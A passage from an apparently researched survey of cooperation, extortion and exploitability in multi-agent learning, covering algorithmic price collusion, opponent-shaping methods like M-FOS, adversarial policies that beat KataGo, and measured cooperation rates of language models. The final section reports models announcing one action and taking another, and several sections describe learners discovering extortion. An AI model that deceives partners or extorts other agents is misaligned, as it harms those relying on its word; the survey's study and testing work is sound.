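For example, the second seller can choose its price at random so that, for any p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, it charges p or more with probability 1/(ep). It then charges exactly 1 with probability 1/e. If the learner charges slightly less than p, it sells with probability 1/(ep) and earns about p × 1/(ep) = 1/e, whichever p in this range it picks. A small adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best choice, and the learner then learns to charge that price. The learner sells in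 the 37% of rounds in which its rival charges 1, and the rival sells in the rest at an average price of 0.58. Each seller earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

Economists usually assume that prices stay this high only if sellers threaten to punish undercutting or one of them fails to maximise its profit. Here the second seller never reacts, so it can't threaten anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a no-swap-regret learner and a suitable fixed price distribution can even form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller would gain by switching to a different one. The learner benefits too, earning far more than it would under ordinary competition, while buyers pay the higher prices.

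The result depends on one seller committing to its prices. Prices in this market converge to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based no-regret learners, or if both have no swap regret.

Hartline proposes that regulators define competitive pricing as vanishing swap regret and check for it in sales data, without looking at the source code. Such an audit would pass the learner in this example, but it would fail the seller whose prices never react and also a conditional cooperator. In experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that remembered the previous round learned a pattern like tit-for-tat that kept prices high, though nobody had programmed it to collude. The audit can miss some cases if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs, because high prices can look like competitive prices for sellers with higher costs.

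### Learning from long-run payoffs

To learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has to compare whole policies by their long-run payoffs, taking into account how the opponent responds to each. Comparing policies this way makes the agent vulnerable to extortion.

One of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies shows how. Suppose the opponent cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round (opponent's action, agent's action) | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
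|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the opponent cooperates | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

The strategy forces the relation

opponent's average − 1 = 3 × (agent's average − 1).

The opponent's average gain over the 1 point from mutual defection is always three times the agent's. The agent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns it an average of 21/11 points, or about 1.91, and the opponent 41/11, or about 3.73. An agent that learns to raise its own long-run payoff will move towards this reply, and once it cooperates in every round, its deficit will grow by an average of 1.82 points a round. The opponent also earns more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, so the agent has made departing from cooperation profitable.

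The same strategy averages only 1 point against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' averages equal, and equal averages satisfy the extorter's relation only if both are 1. The fixed agent earns less than the learner would, but an opponent trying to raise its own score has a reason to stop extorting it.

### Opponent shaping

An agent that learns can also try to influence what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method for this, known as LOLA. Each agent has a policy with adjustable parameters, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for the second, and V₁ and V₂ are their long-run payoffs. An ordinary learner changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its payoff and treats the other agent as fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own,

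Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂),

and tries to maximise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · (gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₂).

The last term is large when the other agent's next step also helps the LOLA agent. Since that step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can influence it by adjusting its own policy. For instance, if the LOLA agent cooperates only after the other agent has cooperated, the other agent earns a higher reward by cooperating and learns to do it more often.

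In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also tried a learner that anticipated LOLA's shaping, and it gained nothing extra against LOLA. They took this as a sign that LOLA would be stable, but only among learning rules that improve a policy in small steps.

Later methods exploit the other agent's learning much more. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, which treats the other agent's entire learning process as a larger game. In each move of this game, M-FOS chooses a policy for the next stretch of play, and the other agent then updates. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most reward over many such updates, so it doesn't need to know the other agent's learning rule. LOLA looks only one step ahead and relies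 on a model of that rule.

The experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

| Shaping method | Its average against an ordinary learner | The learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS earned more than it would have through mutual cooperation, while the learner earned less than its security level, the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting in every round. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS first got the learner to cooperate consistently, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection.

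M-FOS learned a policy close to one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies without being programmed with one. It even extorted an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate the best reply, because the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate. But when two M-FOS agents trained against each other, they settled into something like tit-for-tat.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

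Both methods assume that the other agent learns by changing its parameters. Many current AI systems also adapt without changing their parameters, by responding to what has happened so far in the same interaction. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this in-context learning has the same consequences.

They trained small neural networks on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Each network saw the full history of the current game. To show how adaptation, extortion and cooperation are connected, they trained agents in three steps:

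1. An agent played only against simple opponents whose probabilities of cooperating, given the last round, were drawn at random. It learned to work out within a game what kind of opponent it faced and to switch to the best reply.
2. The researchers froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It made the frozen agent adapt towards cooperation and took the larger share of the rewards.
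3. Two agents that had learned extortion in this way then trained against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and each adapted to that pressure within the game. Training reinforced the change, and both became more cooperative.

The second step shows that stopping a learning agent's training does not by itself make the agent safe. The frozen agent's parameters never changed, so it was a fixed policy in the sense used so far. But that policy adapted to whoever it was playing, and the opponent exploited the adaptation just as it could have exploited a change in parameters. Tit-for-tat's guarantee comes from the particular rule it follows, and a frozen network has no such guarantee unless its rule also provides one.

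Weis and colleagues also got learning agents to cooperate with each other without separate steps. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against the simple random opponents, and was never told which it was facing. When the researchers removed the simple opponents or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting. In both cases they no longer needed to work out who the opponent was during the game, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible, and then mutual pressure to cooperate.

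The method is promising because it uses ordinary training and doesn't require a model of how the other agent learns, but it isn't fully reliable. The main results came from an algorithm that predicts how the game will continue and uses the predictions to plan. With a more standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the two extorters in the third step also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Agents that cooperate with their training partners may also still be open to extortion by an unfamiliar agent. To find out, a designer would have to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent to exploit it, as in the second step.

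## Facing an opponent that learns

Suppose the cooperating agent's strategy stays fixed while the opponent keeps learning. In a potential game, tit-for-tat still limits the opponent's lead, because the limit holds for every possible sequence of moves, including any that a learning algorithm produces. But the agent's own earnings depend on whether the learner ends up cooperating.

### Tit-for-tat as the learner's environment

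To a learning opponent, an agent with a fixed policy is part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats play against tit-for-tat as a decision problem with two states, one for each action the learner may have played last.

In a problem like this, some best policy depends only on the state, which leaves the three replies compared earlier: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating. The formulas for their totals still apply if δ is the learner's discount factor instead of the probability of another round. Multiplying them by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as constant defection if

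3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ is at least 1/2, and at least as good as alternating if

3 ≥ 5/(1 + δ),

which means that δ is at least 2/3. The second condition is the stricter one, and it decides whether cooperation is the learner's best policy.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | **5.25** | 5.21 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | **7.81** |
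| 0.8 | **15.00** | 9.00 | 13.89 |

Constant defection is best below 1/4, and alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3. When the learner alternates, it and the agent each average 2.5 points a round.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs and on how harshly the agent punishes. In chicken, the learner needs a discount factor of only 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, 1/2 is also enough against grim trigger, because a learner that has defected once can't restore cooperation, and so can't alternate between defecting and cooperating.

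If the match may also end after any round, the learner should multiply its discount factor by the probability that another round follows. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 70% chance of another round, the result is 0.63, so alternating scores higher than cooperating. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks. A learner that moves between many partners plays fewer consecutive rounds against the same strategy, which works like a lower discount factor.

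Language-model agents also respond to the discount factor. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested them in a game where agents could gossip about one another and cooperated by giving up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.99.

### Learners that miss the benefit

A patient learner can still fail to cooperate if it doesn't observe the last round. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, estimates the value of an action as its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. Without the last round, the learner can't distinguish a tit-for-tat agent about to cooperate from one about to defect, so it adds the same future value to both of its own actions. Defection has the higher immediate payoff, so it gets the higher estimate whatever the discount factor.

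According to the monograph, two agents without memory can sustain only mutual defection. But if one agent plays tit-for-tat and the other is a learner without memory that cooperates with probability p in every round, both average 1 + 3p − p² points. This average is highest at p = 1, when the learner always cooperates. The learner could discover this by trying different values of p for long enough to compare their results, but not by comparing single actions.

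In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that standard reinforcement learning assumes an unchanging environment, but that this assumption fails when the other agents are learning too. Freezing the cooperator makes the learner's task easier in this respect. Against a frozen tit-for-tat agent, for example, the assumption holds if the learner can see the last round.

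### Policy regret

A learner that minimises ordinary regret misses the benefit of cooperation for a related reason, because that measure holds the opponent's moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a repair:

policy regret = (the most that any single action would have earned if played in every round, given how the opponent would have replied) − (the learner's own total).

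The two measures give opposite verdicts on 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat agent that opens with cooperation:

| Learner | Total | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |

Arora, Dekel and Tewari keep policy regret low by running an ordinary no-regret algorithm on blocks of rounds. The algorithm picks one action for each block and receives only the block's average result. This works against any opponent that remembers a fixed number of rounds, as long as the blocks are longer than that memory. With suitable blocks and a standard algorithm, policy regret after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

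Tit-for-tat remembers one round, and blocks of three are enough to make cooperation the better choice:

| Previous block | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Defection | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The same algorithm that would settle on defection round by round therefore settles on cooperation when it chooses in blocks.

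No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against opponents with unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that punishes a particular first move forever. Grim trigger creates much the same problem for a learner. If the learner tries defection even once, for the rest of the match it earns 2 points a round less than it could have, whatever it does. Imitate-if-better and the budget policy with permanent punishment have this drawback too. A learner can learn to cooperate with them only over many separate matches, each with a fresh start.

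Low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies players whose algorithms are stable, meaning the last few rounds hardly affect their next choice. It proves that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a pair ends up defecting. Neither would have gained by cooperating for a few rounds, because the other would barely have reacted. Tit-for-tat gives the learner a reason to cooperate because it reacts at once.

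### How strongly the agent must respond

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, put a number on the reaction that is needed. They use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. It is a potential game, like every symmetric game with two actions. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects, and let r = p − q. One more act of cooperation costs the learner c and raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, which is worth br. Cooperating more therefore pays if

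r > c/b.

For a learner that discounts the future, the condition becomes δr > c/b. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, the largest possible value. An agent that always reciprocates cooperation but forgives half of all defections has r = 1/2, so a patient learner has a reason to cooperate with it only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 agents that all learned at once, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each agent started with random values of p and q, played everyone, and repeatedly moved its two probabilities in the direction that raised its average payoff fastest. When all agents had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population ended up playing generous tit-for-tat and forgiving about half of all defections.

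In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving. The slow learners in the mixed population still had high values of p at that point, and these reciprocators later made cooperation advantageous for the others. To check this, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The mixed population still reached cooperation after they gave everyone the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection after they gave it varied rates. They also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. Those with varied rates recovered in all 500 simulations, and those with uniform rates never did.

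The slow learners reciprocated for a while, as a frozen reciprocator does permanently. But this result is for large populations, and outcomes were mixed with only ten agents. Each agent also used the same strategy against all its partners, so it responded to their average behavior, which a single frozen tit-for-tat agent among 2,500 would hardly change. A designer who expects an agent to induce cooperation in a learner should check that the learner can treat that agent differently from its other partners.

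### Frozen agents that induce cooperation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained agents for this purpose. Their agent sees only its own rewards. It learns a model that predicts how the other player will respond to each of its actions, and it estimates the other player's payoff by imagining itself in that player's position. It learns two policies from these estimates:

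- The cooperative policy adds the other player's estimated payoff to the agent's own.
- The defecting policy subtracts it.

During play, the agent switches between cooperation and punishment much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent does, with two differences. Its running total tracks its own losses from the other player's actions rather than the other player's gains, and each punishment lasts a fixed number of steps.

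Morri and colleagues froze trained agents and paired each with a learner using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The games were a stag hunt, the traveler's dilemma, and a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone does badly. In this version of the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

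| Joint payoff per round | Two PPO learners | Frozen agent and PPO learner | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 20 |

The learner exploited the agent when the agent had no defecting policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always used its cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points, while the learner averaged 3.7. The switching agent also worked when it was still learning during play, although the joint payoff in the traveler's dilemma reached only 16.8 in that case.

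The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are potential games, but the traveler's dilemma is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint payoff of 5.99 is possible only if the players nearly always cooperate, so neither can be far ahead per round. But these results cover only one kind of learner, trained to earn points for itself, so they don't limit what a learner trained to get ahead of its opponent could do.

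Punishment was also less useful when the main difficulty was coordination. In a game where two players pick apples and must clean a river for more apples to grow, PPO learners cleaned more when paired with the switching agent. However, the joint payoff averaged 16, compared with 18 with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, and results varied widely between runs.

### Learners that try extortion

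A learner may also discover extortion, which lets it take the larger share of the gains when the other agent adapts to it. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable. They call a strategy unbending if demanding a larger share always lowers the extorter's payoff.

One example in the usual prisoner's dilemma is a generous zero-determinant strategy that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after the four possible outcomes of the last round, in the same order as before. With this strategy, the agent's shortfall from 3 points is always twice the opponent's. The extortion factor in the next table is the extorter's gain over the 1 point from mutual defection, divided by the agent's gain.

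| Extortion factor | Extorter's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

A learner that adjusts its extortion factor to earn more will lower it towards 1. Tit-for-tat punishes extortion more severely, holding both players to 1 point at any factor above 1, so a learner that changes only the factor, in small steps, earns no more until it stops extorting altogether.

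The trade-off for this gentler slope is that the generous strategy can fall behind its opponent. The gap grows by 0.8 points a round against an opponent with an extortion factor of 3, and by 1.11 against a constant defector, for as long as the game lasts. PSO Gambler, which an optimisation algorithm produced for prisoner's dilemma tournaments, can also fall behind. Chen and Fu found it to be unbending, but a constant defector gains about 1 point a round on it, even though the defector would earn more by cooperating. These strategies suit a designer who wants a cooperative partner and can tolerate scoring less than that partner.

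Some unbending strategies can also leave a learner stuck at a low payoff. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies learners that improve their strategy in small steps in the donation game. With a benefit of b = 4 and a cost of c = 1, one of its unbending strategies cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 3/4 after only the learner defected, 0 after only the learner cooperated, and 5/16 after mutual defection. The learner would earn 3 points a round if it always reciprocated cooperation. But if it starts out reciprocating cooperation less than one time in seven and never cooperates after a defection, every small increase in cooperation lowers its payoff. It ends up always defecting and earns about 2.22 points a round.

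Tit-for-tat doesn't create this trap in the donation game. Its response depends only on the learner's last move, so cooperating more raises the learner's payoff under the same condition, r > c/b, wherever the learner starts. Chen and Fu show that generous zero-determinant strategies also lead the learner to full reciprocity from any starting point.

People don't always behave like payoff-maximising learners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with fixed extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully even though they lost points by refusing. A reanalysis of a similar experiment in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* also casts doubt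 on whether selfish learning fully explains how people adapt. An agent that deals with people may therefore need to offer a split that is fair as well as profitable.

### Exploration

A learner that has settled on defection must try cooperation again to find out that it earns more. Against tit-for-tat, the learner scores 1 point less in the first round than it would by defecting, and the reward comes a round later. How much a learner explores can therefore affect whether it ends up cooperating or defecting.

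Geng and colleagues studied learning players in their prisoner's dilemma with a prosperous and a degraded state. Both players learn, so neither is a fixed reciprocator. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Any defection sends the game to the degraded state, where both earn nothing and the chance of recovery is 5% a round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weak exploration, the learners reached cooperation from about half of all starting points. With three times as much exploration, they reached cooperation from every starting point. Still more exploration undermined cooperation, because it weakened the learners' preference for cooperating as well as for defecting.

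The prosperous state is a potential game on its own, but the whole game isn't one when players can randomise, because how long that state lasts depends on both players' policies. The incentive to cooperate here comes from the environment rather than from a reciprocating agent, and exploration only helps learners find it.

Exploration can also backfire against an agent that never forgives. In any long enough match, a learner that keeps exploring at random will defect against grim trigger, which then defects permanently.

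### Learners in games without a potential

If the game has no potential function, the learner can extend its lead over tit-for-tat indefinitely by repeating some cycle of actions. A learner that seeks points will adopt such a cycle only if the cycle also earns it more points than cooperating would.

In the traveler's dilemma, the lower bidder finishes each round 4 points ahead, however small the difference between the bids. A learner can therefore beat tit-for-tat by lowering its bid one step at a time from 9 to 2, then returning to 10. It wins eight rounds and loses one, gaining 28 points on tit-for-tat every nine rounds. But it averages only 6.67 points a round, when it could earn 10 by always bidding 10. As in the duopoly with a price floor, a learner has a reason to play the cycle only if its reward depends on being ahead.

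The C/D/E game has no such protection, because cycling through D, E and C gives the learner a higher payoff than cooperating. Each move in the cycle is the best immediate reply to tit-for-tat's next move. So a learner that maximizes only its current payoff will play the cycle if it can see the previous round, and the cycle remains the best policy at every discount factor. With three states and three actions, the learner has only nine combinations to try before it finds the cycle.

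A simpler learner may do less harm. Suppose the learner chooses an action for ten rounds at a time, as in the method for reducing policy regret. Whatever it played in the previous block, cooperating averages at least 2.7 points a round, defecting at most 1.4 and playing E at most 0.4. The learner settles on cooperation because it never switches fast enough to profit from the cycle. The memory that lets a learner discover cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also lets it discover exploitation in the C/D/E game. Tit-for-tat can therefore look safe in a test against a weak learner even though a better learner would exploit it.

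If the designer replaces tit-for-tat with a policy that punishes defection, the learner must also be able to notice that defecting earns less than cooperating. The three-round punishment described earlier for the C/D/E game leaves a defector only 0.25 points worse off, on average, over four rounds. Because the minimax mixture is random, the defector's total has a standard deviation of 2.25, so the learner would need roughly 320 repetitions, or about 1,300 rounds, before the difference reached two standard errors. With ten rounds of punishment, a defector averages 27.5 points over eleven rounds instead of the 33 from cooperating, and a few repetitions are enough. The longer punishment also makes a persistent defector's lead grow more slowly, by 5 points every eleven rounds instead of every four. However, a learner that explores often will keep both players in punishment for much of the match.

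## Testing a trained or language-model agent for exploitability

The limits proved so far apply to exact rules. A trained network or a language model may behave like tit-for-tat in almost every match but depart from it after some unusual history of moves, and a determined opponent will try to find that history. A designer can't tell from the agent's parameters which histories cause these departures, and so has to measure its behaviour.

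### The procedure

1. Write down the payoffs for every action the agent can take and choose the criterion, such as a limit on the opponent's lead or protection of the agent's security level. Then calculate λ, the rate at which an opponent can gain on tit-for-tat. If λ is above zero, making the agent more like tit-for-tat won't limit the lead.
2. Estimate how the agent replies to each history. In the prisoner's dilemma, start with how often it cooperates after each outcome of the last round, then check whether earlier rounds or the round number change its replies.
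3. Find the best reply to the agent. If a few probabilities describe its behaviour well, a program can calculate the reply exactly. Otherwise, freeze the agent and train an adversary against it. It takes two adversaries, one rewarded for its lead and one for its own payoff, because they may play differently.
4. Report the adversary's lead and the agent's own payoff separately. In chicken, an agent can stay within 3 points of its opponent and still earn almost nothing.
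5. Repeat the test with different wording, match lengths and payoffs, and with a third action. Tit-for-tat plays the same way whatever the wording, length or payoffs, so an agent that changes its play is following some other rule. A third action can also turn a safe game into an unsafe one, so λ has to be calculated again.

An agent that keeps learning after release needs a test that spans several of its updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one language model to influence another that learns between matches. The first model updates only after the learner has updated several times, so training can reward it for moves that help it in later matches. An adversary trained within single matches would miss these moves.

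### Why a failed search proves little

An agent's exploitability is the most that any possible opponent could gain from it, and a search tries only some opponents. So

gain of the best opponent found ≤ gain of the best possible opponent.

A successful attack proves that the agent is at least that exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Tests against a fixed set of opponents have the same weakness. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), they can give high scores to brittle agents that have learned those opponents' flaws. For its own tests, the paper calculates an exact best reply by linear programming, which is possible only when the game is small enough.

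Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat, except that if its opponent opens with one specific sequence of ten moves, it cooperates for the rest of the match. There are 1,024 possible ten-move sequences, so a thousand matches against a random opponent would have a 38% chance of missing the one that works. A trained adversary might miss it too, because it gets no reward for playing the first nine moves correctly. An opponent that knew the sequence would gain 5 points in every later round.

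The best-known real case comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes an adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs. In its main attack, it lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

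Millions of games of self-play had made KataGo extremely strong on average, but its usual opponents never tried this attack. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

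A falling attack score is therefore hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against adversaries trained on frozen versions of it. The adversaries earned about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or the later versions' weaknesses may have been harder to find. Either way, an opponent can earn at least about 0.25 units a round against the later versions.

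A designer who needs an upper limit on exploitation can add a few lines of code that apply the score-keeping rule described earlier, overriding the network whenever the opponent is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 5-point limit then holds whatever the network does in the other rounds. In a game where every action loses to another, the code would need to use the budget policy's permanent punishment instead.

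### How closely language models follow tit-for-tat

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. In the ten games that involve cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected.

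These two rates are enough for a rough version of the third step. If an agent always followed them in the usual prisoner's dilemma, its opponent's best long-run reply would be to always cooperate, always defect, or alternate. The table shows what the opponent would earn from each, with the best reply in bold.

| Agent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent alternates | Opponent always defects | Constant defector's lead per round |
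|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | **3.00** | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | **2.78** | 2.42 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | **2.51** | 2.18 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | **1.94** | 1.87 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | **2.12** | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.86 | **1.91** | 1.14 |
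| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.12 | **1.89** | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 0.56 | **1.04** | 0.05 |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to tit-for-tat. An opponent earns the most by cooperating with it, but a constant defector's lead would still grow to about 230 points over 1,000 rounds, whereas exact tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind. GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 forgive more often. They also fail to return cooperation in a third to a half of cases, so an opponent has little reason to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards defectors. GPT-5 Nano is hard to exploit only because it almost never cooperates.

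These figures are approximate because the rates combine different games and opponents, and some come from few observations. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% is based on 179 rounds, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points even if the rounds are independent. A constant defector might therefore gain between 0.07 and 0.38 points a round.

Two rates also can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate straight after a defection, but tit-for-tat also defects at that point. The two rules differ when an opponent defects once and then returns to cooperating, so a test has to include that history. Earlier experiments suggest that some language models may not resume cooperating. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after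 a single bad experience. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which people and language models found it difficult to restore trust after a betrayal.

The models also depart from tit-for-tat in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of matches in round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Exact tit-for-tat would have cooperated only about 72% of the time, because Claude's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds immediately before its decisions. Defecting in the last round doesn't make Gemini exploitable, but an opponent that expects it has less reason to cooperate in round nine. A test that hides the number of rounds from the models would miss the last-round defection.

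Affonso reports overall cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models didn't all face the same opponents. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, facing each rule once in each game. The other sixteen also played one another. GPT-5 Nano's opponents had cooperated in only 31% of the preceding rounds, partly in response to its own defections.

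Results for one version of a model are a poor guide to how the next will behave. Among models that faced the same opponents, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models in Affonso's study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026 their developers had all released newer models, which none of the experiments described here covers. A designer should therefore repeat the test after every model update.

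The wording of the prompt also matters. Affonso randomised the action labels but didn't test different cover stories or goals on a large scale. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which entered language models in a tournament with classical strategies, notes that the instructions heavily influence how a model plays. Its pilot study tried several prompts and kept the most consistent one. That makes sense for comparing models, but a test for exploitability needs the prompts that change the agent's behaviour most.

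*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an audit closer to the fifth step. It runs ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with different configurations of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), 30 times per condition. Thirty matches against an opponent that always defects give 270 replies to a defection. Even if a model never forgave, its true forgiveness rate could still be about 1%.

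### Trained adversaries

Fixed opponents don't look for weaknesses. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained opponents that do. They used standard reinforcement learning to train language models on the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, and on two games in which players divide items, one with conversation and one without. The models were inclined to cooperate before training but became greedy. They could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was running with little reasoning and cooperated too readily.

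Piche and colleagues also trained agents to reciprocate, using a method called Advantage Alignment. It adds a term to the usual training signal for each action:

added weight ∝ (how much better than expected the agent has recently done) × (how much better than expected the other player does now).

This term reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly. When Piche and colleagues froze an agent trained this way and let a new learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation.

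This test follows the third step closely and is better evidence than a tournament. But the learner was trained to raise its own reward, so the result is weak evidence about an opponent whose goal is to outscore the agent. As with the Go defences, a different or longer search might still find an exploit.

### Partners that lie

Unlike tit-for-tat, a language model may respond to what the other player says. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, each with five players and ten rounds. In every round, each player made a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced.

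How often a model did something other than what it had announced depended on the game. Claude never did this in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 62% of the time in a game where a single volunteer had to give up some reward for the whole group. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

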